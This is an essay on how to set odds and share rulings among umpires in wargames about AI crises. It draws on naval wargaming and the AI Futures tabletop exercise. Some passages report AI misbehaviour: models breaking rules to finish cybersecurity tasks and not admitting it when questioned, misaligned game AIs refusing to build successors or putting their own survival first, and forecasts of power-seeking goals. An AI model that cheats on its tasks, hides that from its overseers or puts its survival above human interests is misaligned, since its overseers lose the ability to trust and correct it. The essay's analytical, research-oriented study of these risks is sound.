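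It's less clear how well either method works for an AI crisis. Cooke's method needs test questions that resemble the real ones. An organiser could ask experts to predict next month's results in published safety tests, but someone who does that well may be no better at judging whether a government would seize a data centre. Discussion may not bring experts' estimates closer together either. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament in which AI specialists and people with excellent forecasting records debated for months. At the end, the median specialist still put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster at 0.38 per cent.

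Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at CNA, doubts that this sort of effort improves a game much. In the proceedings that Burns and colleagues edited, he argues that the largest error in any wargame comes from people's inability to predict their own future decisions, so refining the underlying model changes little. That is a good reason not to spend a year perfecting the table. It matters less if the aim is to stop an umpire from adjusting the odds during play, because a rough number fixed in advance works as well as a refined one.

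### The Halsey tables

The Naval War College has used tables in its Halsey games for two decades. Halsey Alfa, which began in 2003, has student officers fight a naval war against a strong opponent in the Pacific. Halsey Bravo began in 2007 and covers the Middle East. Both groups repeatedly play two or three scenarios set one to three years ahead to learn what works best for each side. Most of the tables are spreadsheets, and Burns and colleagues report that all the teams have equal access to them. Umpires assess every shot, singly or in batches. They work in a semi-rigid style, so the tables don't bind them completely.

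Open tables change what players argue about. A team that loses a ship can look up the odds and blame its plan or its luck. If it thinks a number is wrong, it can say so before the next game, and the staff can correct it for both sides.

Designers of AI games have a reason to be more careful about showing players the odds. The Halsey students are looking for the best plan, so they should know the odds. But the head of an AI company in a real crisis would not know an audit's true chances and might believe they were 70 per cent. Players who have read "25 per cent" in the table will order fewer audits than that person would. A designer who wants to see how people act on their own beliefs can seal the table before play and open it afterwards, which binds the umpire just as much as an open table does.

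The Halsey numbers come from real operations, exercises, weapons tests, campaign studies and intelligence assessments, as well as a book of results that the staff compiled from earlier student games. A mistake in one of those games could therefore be reused later as data. This problem would be worse in an AI game that built its table from its own past rulings, with much less outside evidence to expose the error.

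Even the Halsey staff can't put everything in a table. Craig Koerner, who described the programme at the conference, said missile strikes are relatively easy to assess, but nobody really knows how to model a headquarters so overloaded that it fails to notice a vulnerable unit. Attendees also heard that umpires lack tables for how information campaigns affect public opinion. Both gaps would matter in an AI game, where much of the action involves overloaded officials and frightened publics.

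### Dice for the AI's goals

In the AI Futures exercise, the person who plays the AI draws its goals at random from a distribution that includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. Adler drew a character that was not evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. The draw affects the rest of the game. In one session, misaligned AIs refused to build more capable successors because they doubted they could control them.

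Dice are a sensible way to decide whether the first very capable AI shares human values. AI experts probably disagree about this more than about any other question, and a facilitator who chose the answer would be choosing much of the plot. But someone still had to set the odds by deciding how many faces of the die meant a misaligned AI.

That was presumably the staff of the AI Futures Project, since they developed the exercise. The distribution doesn't seem to be public. The project's *About Us* page says the team has run more than 30 sessions, the AI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't, and groups can request the exercise through a form. It gives no odds, and neither does Adler. Outside organisers can evidently get the materials, because Sentient Futures ran the exercise once "as is" before adapting it. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* guessed that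 the rules were ready for publication and asked to see them, which suggests they weren't easy to find.

The closest public document is *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*. Lifland said in the AXRP interview that the team asked what goals the AI in their story would have, realised they didn't know, and wrote out the possibilities. As he remembers, the goal they finally gave it had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right. The forecast contains separate estimates by three of the scenario's writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Lifland, of the chance that each kind of goal would feature prominently in the AI's behaviour.

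| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goals in its written instructions | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What its developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Earning reward in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Stand-ins for reward, such as gaining power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

These three people work closely together, but their figures in the fourth row differ by a factor of ten. Kokotajlo describes the group as extremely uncertain.

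It isn't clear whether the exercise uses these figures, and they couldn't serve directly as odds for a single roll, because an AI can have several goals at once and each column adds up to 250 per cent or more. A designer could scale each column down to 100 per cent and draw one goal. The AI would then get one of the first two goals, which its developers would welcome, 15 per cent of the time on Kokotajlo's numbers, 14 per cent on Larsen's and 32 per cent on Lifland's. Or the designer could roll for each row separately and give the AI every goal that comes up. At least one of the two welcome goals would then appear 36, 34 and 64 per cent of the time, though often alongside less welcome ones. Switching from the first method to the second at least doubles the chance of a partly well-meaning AI, even though the forecasts are the same.

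Readers of reports on these sessions need to know the odds used to draw the AI's alignment. Otherwise they can't learn anything about AI from a report that it turned out to be misaligned in most games, since the odds may have made that likely from the start. Once readers know the odds, they can set that part of the result aside and look at what the players did after the draw. The organisers could publish the odds without spoiling a session, because players still wouldn't know what the AI player drew.

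### Does the influence just move to the designer?

Fixing the odds before play still leaves the designer with much influence over outcomes. The designer picks the rows in the table of odds, the experts who estimate them and the rule for pooling their estimates, and also decides how rows combine, which can matter more than any single number in the table. Some of the designer's choices are never put to a dice roll. The AI Futures exercise begins in April 2027 of its scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen the model's weights, so no team can roll to prevent the theft. That may be a fair starting point, since the AI Futures Project chose it as the last moment in its scenario that felt close to a robust prediction.

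Pete Pellegrino, who leads umpiring for the Naval War College's wargames, says that an expert who rules from judgement is still following rules, but internal ones built from personal experience. This weakens the objection, because on this view the umpire was always using a table that nobody else could read. Writing the numbers down at least lets critics identify the ones they disagree with.

A designer who fixes an audit's odds in January also can't know which team will need a successful audit in March, so they can't set the odds to rescue a team in trouble or punish an annoying one. A general lean towards pessimism can still affect every row, though, and its effects compound as the game goes on.

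To counter that lean, the organisers need people who don't share it. A critic of the designer could choose half the panel. The organisers could also pay for corrections, as the AI Futures Project does for its written scenario. The project offers $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast. The same offer for a game's table of odds would cost little.

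### What a single number conceals

A table that gives an audit a 31 per cent chance of working looks the same whether six experts all said 31 or their answers ran from 5 to 70. Readers can't tell whether the experts agreed that audits are unreliable or disagreed about whether audits work at all. Philip Dupree of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory told the Naval War College conference that a number from a wargame is meaningless without the prose that explains its context.

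Printing the range beside the pooled figure is an easy improvement, but it doesn't change how the game plays. The designer can go further by drawing one of the six experts at random at the start and using that person's estimate for every audit in the game. A single audit still has a 31 per cent chance of success, but the chance that three audits all miss the hidden aim rises from 33 per cent with the pooled figure to 43 per cent. This is because every audit will probably fail if the expert drawn is a pessimist.

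The second version better reflects what the experts believe. If the uncertainty is about whether auditing works on such models at all, one failure makes the next more likely, and a fresh roll at 31 per cent ignores that. The AI Futures exercise uses this method for the AI's goals, which a single draw fixes for the whole session. A designer can also run the same game under each of two rival tables, which preserves the disagreement instead of averaging it.

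Going back to words like "unlikely" would obscure more than using a number does. When someone calls an event impossible, Mouat suggests asking them for the percentage chance.

### When a table expires

Odds based on AI capabilities can go out of date quickly. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched a reasoning test, described in *ARC-AGI-3*. Humans could solve every environment in the test, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. A designer at the time might reasonably have entered 1 per cent in a row about whether an AI can work out an unfamiliar puzzle that people can solve. If a later model scored 70 per cent on the same test, that entry would be about seventy times too low.

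A score can also depend on how the testers set up the run, so even an up-to-date row would need to specify the conditions. Otherwise, two honest people could fill it in with different numbers.

Designers often know that their numbers are out of date and use them anyway. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median date for the arrival of very advanced AI had moved later by the time *AI 2027* came out. Moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of work, so the team made few changes. The estimates of computing power were easier to adjust because little of the plot depended on them. A game's designer can make the odds easier to update by keeping them on a separate sheet that the story doesn't rely on.

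Each row can then have its own expiry date. A row about what models can do might last three months or until the next major release, while one about how long a legislature takes to pass a law could last for years. When a row expires, the designer asks the panel again and keeps the old version so readers can match each game to the odds it used.

A session that starts in 2028 and covers two fictional years can't use one number throughout for what AI can do. Tying the row to the model's abilities works better than tying it to a date. The row can then give one chance of catching a model that matches a good engineer and a lower chance of catching one that outperforms the whole company, and the experts don't have to agree on when such a model will arrive.

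### Which rows can rest on measurements

Mouat lists several sources for odds, from a marksman's record of hits to weapons trials to personal judgement, and puts politics, morale and cyber operations among the things nobody can measure. Few of the odds in an AI game can be based on anything like the marksman's record. However, simple arithmetic gives the time it takes to copy a model's weights, and some data now exists on how often AI systems break rules.

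In 2026, the AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. A designer could use these figures for a row such as "the model breaks an explicit rule to finish its task".

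The designer would still have to decide which of these models the fictional one resembles, and the choice matters because the highest cheating rate is about 1.8 times the lowest. All three OpenAI models cheated more often than either Anthropic model. But a designer who concluded from this that one company's AI is more trustworthy might have to reverse the table if a later test, with newer models and other tasks, found the opposite.

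CyberScoop reports that the institute found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and that researchers attribute cheating to training methods. A designer therefore can't estimate how often a 2028 model would cheat by projecting how capable it will be. To fill in the row, the designer would also have to invent the fictional company's training methods.

The institute's rates are per test run, so they can't be used directly as the odds for a turn in an AI game, which may cover three months. If each task were an independent chance to cheat, a model with the lowest of these rates, 7.8 per cent, would be almost certain to cheat at least once in 100 tasks. Even a rate of 1 per cent would give a 63 per cent chance. A company that uses its model for thousands of tasks a turn can be almost sure of some cheating. The designer should probably assume that cheating occurs and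 roll the die only to decide whether anyone notices.

When researchers at the AI Security Institute asked models about their behaviour, the models didn't consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The institute concluded that asking a model is not a reliable way to detect cheating. A player who orders the company to question its AI should therefore not get good odds of a confession.

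The designer can't use these figures to set the odds that a model tries to seize power. A model that seizes power is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, rather than taking a banned shortcut to an assigned goal, as in the tests. The stakes are also much higher, and a capable model might behave differently if it could tell a test from the real thing. With 475 runs, the sampling error on the institute's rates is only about three percentage points either way, but nobody can calculate the error in applying those rates to a crisis. The designer should therefore mark that row as the panel's opinion.

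## Using several umpires

Players will try things the table of odds doesn't cover, however long it is, and someone has to rule on them. Organisers can share those rulings among several people. This practice dates back to at least 1912. The U.S. Naval War College handbook quotes a description from that year of an umpire staff with an umpire, a recorder and an assistant umpire for each side.

An organiser who reports using "a panel" could mean that the umpires ruled jointly, ruled separately and averaged their answers, took turns, or worked in pairs chosen because they disagreed about AI risk.

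### Four ways to share the rulings

A joint panel discusses each order until it can announce one ruling. Seminar games at the US Naval Postgraduate School usually have a facilitator and a panel of experts, according to Burns and colleagues. Members of a joint panel catch one another's mistakes, which reduces noise unless everyone follows the most forceful person. But joint panels don't reduce bias that all the members share. If every member thinks audits rarely catch a model that hides its aims, the panel will agree quickly, and players will find its ruling harder to challenge than one person's opinion.

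Umpires can instead write down their odds separately and let someone else combine them. Epstein describes a version that Tom Mouat uses in professional games. Every participant estimates the odds alone, and they all reveal their numbers at once. In groups of fewer than about twenty, the median is used so that one extreme answer can't skew the result. Someone also records the spread of the answers. Separate estimates reduce noise more dependably than discussion does, because one careless answer can't influence the others, but they don't correct a bias that all the umpires share.

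Under rotation, umpires take turns ruling, changing after each turn or each game. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023), a guide to games about changing people's attitudes and behaviour, recommends rotating both players and adjudicators between games. Rotation limits how far one umpire's bias can compound, though it doesn't reduce noise or shared bias in any single ruling. In the earlier five-step example, a good ending had a 3 per cent chance under the cautious umpire and 17 per cent under the hopeful one. If the two alternate from step to step, the chance is 6 or 9 per cent, depending on who starts.

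Rotating umpires between games leaves the gap between 3 and 17 per cent in place, which is useful if the organisers report each umpire's results separately. A commentary in War on the Rocks lists adjudication teams among the variables that make wargames hard to run as experiments. If the same person umpires every game, nobody can see how the choice of umpire affects the results.

In an opposed pair, the organisers choose two umpires with contrary views on AI risk and average their odds. Averaging only two people's odds can't reduce noise much, but where one umpire leans towards disaster and the other away from it, their biases partly cancel. Of the four arrangements, only this one directly addresses a bias that like-minded umpires would share, and it works only on questions where the two umpires differ.

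### The limit on averaging

How much averaging helps depends on how similar the umpires' mistakes are. Suppose several umpires estimate an audit's chance of success, and each misses the figure that a perfectly informed umpire would give. The variance of their average error, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of one umpire's error, roughly how far off that umpire usually is, and n is the number of umpires. The correlation between two umpires' errors is ρ (rho), which is 0 if one umpire's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The formula assumes all the umpires are equally accurate and count equally. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a paper on combining automated judges, gives an equivalent formula and links it to a 1965 result in survey statistics.

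Multiplying out the brackets splits the variance into two parts. The first, ρσ², comes from error the umpires share. It doesn't depend on n, so adding umpires doesn't reduce it. The second, (1 − ρ)σ²/n, comes from each umpire's individual error and shrinks as the panel grows.

If a single umpire is typically off by 15 percentage points (σ = 0.15), three independent umpires reduce the spread to 0.15/√3, or about 0.09. If the three umpires' errors instead have a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 0.0225 × (0.6 + 0.4/3) = 0.0165, so the spread is √0.0165, or about 0.13. With the same correlation and unlimited umpires, the spread would still be 0.15 × √0.6, or about 0.12. The table gives the same calculation for panels of other sizes, in percentage points.

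| Umpires | Independent (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 9.9 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 12.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 8.2 | 11.6 |

*RoPoLL* (2026), which studies panels of AI judges, gives a limit of 1/ρ on a panel's effective size, where ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. If umpires' errors correlate at 0.6, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 1.7 independent umpires, so two independent umpires do better. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) derives the same limit for panels of experts.

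The 0.6 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the correlation for rulings on AI takeovers, because that would require knowing the right answers. It could be high, though, because an organiser who recruits umpires by writing to colleagues will probably get people who read the same papers and attend the same workshops. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising, for example, compared notes between games.

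Such a panel also looks more reliable than it is, because a shared error doesn't show up as disagreement. At a correlation of 0.6, the umpires' answers would typically scatter around their average by about 9.5 points, compared with 15 for independent umpires. An analyst who assumed the three umpires were independent would estimate from that scatter that their average was off by about 5.5 points, when it would actually be off by 12.8.

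Adding three more umpires from the same network to a panel of three such umpires lowers the spread only from 12.8 points to 12.2. Replacing one of the original three with an outsider whose errors are independent lowers it to 10.2. An outsider may know less about AI, but by the same arithmetic, their errors could be 1.8 times as large as those of the umpire they replace before the swap made the panel worse. A specialist in arms inspections or a former legislative aide might well meet that standard on many rulings, though probably not on whether a model can detect that someone is testing it.

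Agreement among umpires is not suspicious in itself, because the formula concerns correlated errors, not correlated answers. Three engineers who give the same figure for how long it takes to copy a model's weights may all have calculated it correctly.

### Choosing umpires who disagree

If two umpires tend to err in opposite directions, ρ is negative. At −0.5, a pair has a spread of 7.5 points, which is smaller than that of three independent umpires. This advantage is hard to extend to larger panels, because a third umpire has to err in the same direction as one of the others at least some of the time. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes, the average correlation in a panel can't fall below −1/(n − 1), which is −1 for two umpires but only −0.5 for three.

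It is harder to find umpires who disagree on the rulings that matter, because views on AI risk cover many separate questions. Someone who fears extinction and someone who finds that fear absurd may both believe that governments are slow and incompetent. Averaging their odds would balance the rulings on hidden aims but leave a strong shared bias in every ruling on regulation. To check for this, organisers can ask candidates to set odds for a dozen varied sample orders, then pair people whose answers differ instead of relying on their reputations.

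Whoever chooses a pair of umpires with opposing views can still bias their average. Estimates of 20 and 80 per cent average 50, but an organiser who pairs a mild optimist at 55 with an extreme pessimist at 5 gets 30 and can still call the panel balanced. Letting each camp nominate its own umpire makes this harder. Even a fairly chosen pair may be less accurate than one of its members, because the truth may be closer to that umpire's estimate than to the average. The case for pairing is that organisers don't know in advance which umpire will be more accurate.

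Mouat's median also works badly for a panel that includes a lone dissenter. If two colleagues say 30 and 35 per cent and an outsider says 70, the median is 35, the same as if the outsider had said 40. The ordinary average is 45. Using the median limits the effect of a wild answer, but it also limits the effect of the only independent one. When two umpires hold opposed views and a third is in between, the median is usually the third umpire's number, so the other two estimates hardly affect the result.

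### How often do umpires agree?

Wargamers seem to have published almost nothing on how often human umpires agree when judging the same order. Football refereeing is a rough comparison. In *Towards AI-Powered Video Assistant Referee System (VARS) for Association Football* (2024), 15 referees judged whether the same incidents were fouls and how severe they were. Their agreement was 0.213 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among players who judged the incidents was almost the same, at 0.223.

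Experience helped somewhat. The seven referees who worked in their country's top league reached a consensus on 16 per cent of the incidents, compared with 2 per cent for the less senior group. The less senior referees were split among three of the four possible decisions on 38 per cent of the incidents.

Referees share a rulebook and spend years learning to apply it. Umpires in an AI game do neither, so they could easily agree less. However, some disagreements matter less in a game with dice. Two referees who disagree about a yellow card reach different decisions, but two umpires who set an audit's odds at 40 and 55 per cent produce different outcomes on only three faces of a twenty-sided die.

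Organisers could measure agreement without running a new game by giving every umpire the same orders from an old one. This would show how much the umpires' rulings vary, but not whether they share a bias. The amount of disagreement over a single order may not help identify fragile rulings either. In Epstein's experiment with AI judges, how far the panel members differed didn't predict which rulings were fragile.

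### Estimates before discussion

A joint panel can lose the benefit of having several members as soon as one speaks. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, which found that social influence brings people's estimates closer together without making them more accurate. It also cites later work that found the effect depends on who influences whom. A panel in which everyone looks to one senior member is therefore riskier than one whose members all influence each other.

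That risk is high when an umpire's employer or thesis supervisor is on the panel. If the senior member opens with "audits never work", a junior colleague who would have given an audit a 50 per cent chance of success may say 25. Psychologists also describe *group polarisation*, in which discussion moves a like-minded group to a more extreme position than its members held at the start. Three umpires who privately give a treaty a 30 per cent chance of success may each offer a different reason for pessimism and settle on 15.

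Umpires may still benefit from talking to each other. Discussion improved the forecasts in the Great Barrier Reef experiment, where people answered privately before and after it and didn't have to agree. Discussion can show umpires that they misread the order or bring out a fact that only one of them knows, and the second private answer lets them use that information without giving in to pressure.

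Some military games already separate judging from discussion. *The Information Warfighter Exercise Wargame* (Paul, Welch and colleagues, 2024) sets out rules for a US Marine Corps game in which a panel of expert judges decides the outcomes of actions using a structured process and dice. The UK Ministry of Defence explains that the judges give each action draft scores before the two teams debate it, then adjust the scores during the debate. Its handbook also recommends hidden voting when a group decides an outcome.

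The same handbook lists disagreement between anthropologists, criminologists and psychologists as a reason people lose confidence in rulings. But if the experts disagree widely about whether a government would nationalise an AI company, readers ought to have less confidence in that ruling. Organisers may be tempted to protect confidence by choosing experts who get along, or by announcing only the agreed answer, which would hide the disagreement from readers.

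### Two hours for 683 orders

In the proceedings by Burns and colleagues, Pete Pellegrino of the Naval War College describes the quarrels that arise when many subject-matter experts (SMEs) umpire a large game, which he calls "SME-on-SME violence". Umpires argue among themselves, but he mostly means disputes between umpires and players. The players receive a report of what their orders achieved, find fault with it and conclude that the umpires don't know what they are doing. The umpires, who can see every side's orders, think the same of the players. Some players stop taking part because the game no longer seems realistic to them.

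Pellegrino traces the disputes to differences in experience and to a lack of any experience of the war being gamed. He says officers have practised their craft in peacetime, and he doubts that anyone could tell him how to repel 20 bombers from sea. Adding umpires wouldn't make up for this inexperience. If none of them has seen such an attack, they will probably all reason from the same exercises and doctrine, so their errors will correlate. Umpires ruling on an AI takeover have a similar problem, because none of them has seen one.

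Time is the other constraint. A typical game at the college lasts five days, with two moves on each full day of play. That leaves umpires about two hours to rule on each move, and late results would delay the next one. In Global 14B, an average move had 683 orders, which the umpires turned into 214 pieces of feedback. Sorting and sequencing the orders can take up to a third of the two hours. If a single panel ruled on the orders one by one in the remaining 80 minutes, it would have seven seconds for each.

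The college's umpires often divide into groups by type of warfare or by region. This makes the work possible, but even with a large staff, one person may decide some orders alone. For example, a single specialist may rule on every submarine. Organisers who claim the benefits of a panel should therefore report how many people ruled on each decisive order, rather than the total number of umpires.

AI wargames are much smaller. If four teams each give two orders a turn, a panel could spend five minutes on each order and finish in 40 minutes, which is still a long wait in a game with half-hour turns. Umpires can be more careful when they have more time. In games that the Navy Warfare Development Command runs by email, umpires have two weeks to rule on each move, and a lead adjudicator reviews the rulings for fairness.

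### Contradictions and compromises

Changing umpires during a game can make its world inconsistent. For example, one umpire might rule in the second turn that an audit failed because nobody can read a model's aims from its internal workings. In the third turn, a different umpire might let a rival company discover the same model's aims in an afternoon. Each ruling is defensible, but the players can no longer learn from what happens. A short list of established facts, passed from each umpire to the next, prevents the worst contradictions, but it also binds later umpires to rulings they would have made differently.

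Joint panels have the opposite weakness. They can produce coherent rulings that nobody believes. Jeremy Sepinsky of CNA sees compromise among experts as a strength. He says they contribute what they know, debate, and settle on a plausible outcome, which deserves more confidence when the experts are more numerous and more knowledgeable. He concedes that Pellegrino's experience may cast doubt on this. Adding experts also helps little if their errors correlate, and experts can compromise for reasons unrelated to what is likely. For example, an umpire who got their way on the audit may yield on the treaty out of politeness.

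When umpires disagree about what happens next, they should average their probabilities rather than compromise on an event. Suppose an American company is about to finish a superhuman model. One umpire expects China to attack the company's data centres, and the other expects China to do nothing. If they compromise on trade sanctions, the game continues from an event that neither of them predicted. If they instead average their probabilities of an attack and roll a die, the outcome will be one that at least one of them finds believable.

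Averaging the umpires' odds can also mislead when the same question keeps coming up, such as whether auditing works at all on a certain model. The organisers can then pick one umpire's view at random, by coin toss if there are two, and keep it for the whole game, as they can with a table built from experts who disagree.

### An arrangement for a one-day game

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the 43 games of Intelligence Rising took almost 200 hours, which is about four and a half hours each. A full-day game therefore has some extra time for shared rulings. A workable staff for four teams is two umpires with opposed views and a facilitator who runs the session but doesn't set odds.

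A few weeks before the game, the organisers ask about six candidate umpires to set odds for a dozen sample orders, covering laboratories, governments and relations between states. They pick two who lean in opposite directions on most of the orders and whose average odds are close to the average for the whole group. A critic of the game's designer nominates at least two of the candidates.

During play, the table of odds settles any order it covers. From the remaining orders, the facilitator picks up to four major ones that could most change the next turn, and either umpire may insist on a different one. The umpires take turns ruling on the minor orders. For each major order, the facilitator states what success and failure would mean, and each umpire writes down the percentage chance of success without talking. If the two numbers are within 20 points, the facilitator averages them, rounds to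 the nearest 5 per cent and has a player roll the die.

If the gap is wider, each umpire gets a minute to explain. Both then write a second number, which doesn't have to be closer to the other's, and the facilitator averages the two in the same way. When a wide gap concerns something that will come up again, such as whether audits work on this model, a coin toss decides whose number applies for the rest of the day, and the facilitator adds the decision to the list of established facts.

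The rulings take three to four minutes for each major order, or about 15 minutes a turn. Each turn also has half an hour of play, so six turns take four and a half hours. A 45-minute briefing, a 45-minute lunch and an hour of debriefing bring the day to seven hours. The 20-point threshold and the limit of four orders are guesses that a rehearsal should test. If the umpires keep running late, it's better to share fewer rulings than to hurry all of them.

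Organisers with only one umpire can still get part of the benefit of using several. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites studies in which averaging two estimates by the same person helped, though less than averaging two people's estimates. It helped more when the person reconsidered from a different premise. A lone umpire could set the odds for an audit, assume they are wrong, think of a reason why, set them again, and average the two numbers.

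## Scoring the players' arguments

An umpire who has no table of outcomes to consult can base the odds on the players' arguments. In a *matrix game*, a player says what they want to happen and why, other players say why it might not, and the strength of the two cases determines the chance of success. The format suits actions that nobody foresaw. *Virtual paradox* (Brynen, 2020) describes a game about new military technology in which one side sent children with blankets and spray paint to blind the other side's armed robots. Players can argue about whether that would work even though no designer would have included it in a table.

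Chris Engle invented the matrix game in 1988. ShadowBox's *Matrix Games* describes him as a clinical social worker at Indiana University. Wargaming Miscellany's *28 years later* (2016), a history by the wargamer Bob Cordery, quotes an early outline in which two players offered opposing accounts of how an event would turn out and argued over which was better. A referee decided if they couldn't agree quickly. By the early 1990s, hobbyists had settled on a standard form of argument consisting of an action, its result and three reasons. Governments used the format later. Zegers's *Matrix Game Methodology* (2011) reports on a series of games that Canadian defence scientists organised for people planning marine security at the 2010 Winter Olympics.

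The referee has always had a lot of power in these games, and one set of hobby rules made that power explicit. A dice table in a comment on Hill Cantons' *Meet matrix* (2011), apparently by Engle, gives an action a 97 per cent chance of success (a roll of 11 or less on two dice) if the referee wants it to happen. This does no harm in a storytelling game, but it would ruin a game intended for learning.

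### From reasons to a dice roll

Tom Mouat, who has run matrix games since 1988, recommends a procedure called "pros and cons" in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (2020). A player states an action with a measurable result and gives reasons why it might happen. The other players then give reasons why it might not. If nobody objects, the action succeeds. Otherwise, someone rolls two six-sided dice, adds 1 for each strong reason and subtracts 1 for each strong objection. The action succeeds on a total of 7 or more.

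When the arguments are evenly matched, an action succeeds if two dice total 7 or more, which happens in 21 of the 36 possible rolls, or 58 per cent of the time. Mouat calls these better-than-even odds a "narrative bias", because they help the story along. A designer who wants an even chance can use a red die and a green die, and let a total of 7 succeed only when the red one is higher. One net argument in favour lowers the required total to 6 and raises the chance of success to 72 per cent, and two raise it to 83. One net objection lowers the chance to 42 per cent, and two lower it to 28.

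Suppose the American government's team orders an AI company to halt a training run, and says the run will stop within a week. It gives three reasons: the company depends on government contracts, the president can use emergency powers against it, and officials can use those powers to cut off the data centre's electricity. The company's team objects that a court would suspend the order and the company could finish the run at a data centre abroad. The Chinese team adds that a halt would give China the lead.

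The umpire has heard six statements and has to decide how many strong arguments they contain. The second and third reasons might be a single argument, since both rely on the same legal authority and a court could block both. The threat to the electricity might deserve extra weight, because a data centre can't run without power and Mouat suggests that a compelling reason could count as two. The Chinese team's objection is about what would follow from a halt, not whether the halt would work. Mouat thinks players who object in this way have already accepted that the action should succeed, but a hurried umpire could easily count the objection anyway.

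| How the umpire counts | For | Against | Net | Chance the run stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity counts double, China's objection is left out | 4 | 2 | +2 | 83% |
| Each reason counts once, China's objection is left out | 3 | 2 | +1 | 72% |
| All six statements count once | 3 | 3 | 0 | 58% |
| Emergency powers and electricity merge, all objections count | 2 | 3 | −1 | 42% |

The players said the same things in every row. An umpire could defend any of these counts except perhaps the third and fourth, which break Mouat's rule about consequences. The dice total 5, 6 or 7 in 42 per cent of rolls, and the run then stops under the first umpire but continues under the last.

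An umpire who believes that governments can't control AI companies will probably find it natural to merge the government's reasons and keep the objections separate. Players may notice this bias less easily than in a free ruling, because the umpire never has to state a probability such as 42 per cent, and the result seems to come from the arguments. The effect also builds up over a game. If an umpire finds one extra argument in favour at each of five evenly matched steps, the chance that all five succeed rises from 7 to 20 per cent.

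The count matters most on close questions. Starting from an even match, the first net argument in favour adds 14 percentage points, while the fourth adds less than 6. So the umpire has the most influence on the rulings where the players disagree most.

If the roll fails, the objections supply a reason for the failure, which Mouat considers a useful feature of the method. But the umpire still has to pick which objection caused the failure, and that choice affects what the player can do next. For example, a government that lost in court can appeal next turn, but if the run has moved abroad, it needs another country's help. Rolling a die to choose between the accepted objections would take this decision away from the umpire.

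### Taking the count away from the umpire

Some games give the umpire even more to judge. In George Mason University's *Game Rules Kaliningrad 2018* (2018), the facilitator judges the strength of the arguments and the difficulty of the action before assigning a modifier. Designers who want to give the umpire less discretion can write rules for counting arguments, limit the modifier, or let the players decide.

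A written rubric for the halted training run might count a reason if it bears on whether the action works, rests on something the game has established or anyone can look up, and would still hold if the other reasons on its side were false. The first condition follows Mouat's point about consequences. The second resembles Balagan's *Proposed Argument Format for Engle Matrix Games*, which asks players to support their arguments from the "matrix", the shared picture of the game world built from the briefings, general knowledge and earlier successes.

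Under this rubric, the electricity threat no longer counts separately, because it fails if the emergency powers do. That leaves the government with two reasons. On the other side, China's objection no longer counts, and the company's plan to move abroad counts only if it has a data centre there. The chance is therefore 58 per cent if it has one and 72 per cent if it doesn't. This range is much narrower than 42 to 83 per cent, and the designer can specify in the company's briefing whether it has a data centre abroad. The rubric has to be short, though, because Mouat aims for half-hour turns with six to eight actors, which leaves about four or five minutes for each action.

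Any rubric that counts reasons ignores how difficult the action is. An action with evenly matched arguments gets a 58 per cent chance of success, whether a government is asking a company for a report or asking China to dismantle its data centres. The designer can correct for this by taking the starting odds from a table fixed in advance and using the arguments only to adjust them. The rubric also needs an exception for decisive facts. If a training run has already finished, a government trying to halt it shouldn't get a roll, even if it gave two good reasons and the company gave only one.

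A cap on modifiers is simpler. If the net modifier must stay between -2 and +2, every roll has a chance of success between 28 and 83 per cent, however many reasons a team gives. In the training-run example this cap would change nothing, because all four umpires stayed within it. A cap of 1 would narrow the range to between 42 and 72 per cent, but would also give a hopeless plan a 42 per cent chance. The older limit of three reasons per player, which OpAnalytics lists as a way to stop players from waffling, saves time but leaves the umpire to decide how much each reason is worth.

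The players can also decide the matter among themselves. In *What is a Matrix Game?*, Engle and Hale-Evans describe a version in which another player sets the number that the die must reach. This takes the decision from the umpire but may give it to a rival. A vote spreads the decision among more players. Mouat suggests a show of hands in which the most senior people vote last, or cards marked "agree", "disagree" and "not sure". A narrow majority with few "not sure" cards suggests a divisive result, which could cause a backlash later in the game.

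Voting on whether an action succeeds discards information about how likely it is to succeed. If all 12 people in a room think that the halt has a 60 per cent chance of working, all 12 may vote that it works, so it always does. A small drop in their estimates, to 40 per cent, can turn that certain success into certain failure. Players also never have to deal with an unlikely event.

Secret estimates avoid this because the players set the probability and a dice roll decides the outcome. Mouat used to count reasons "all the time", but came to think that the method failed to draw on the whole group's knowledge. For policy and analytical games, he now prefers to have everyone present, including people without a role, privately choose a probability card at the same time. He would use the most common card or the median, since both are quicker to find than the average.

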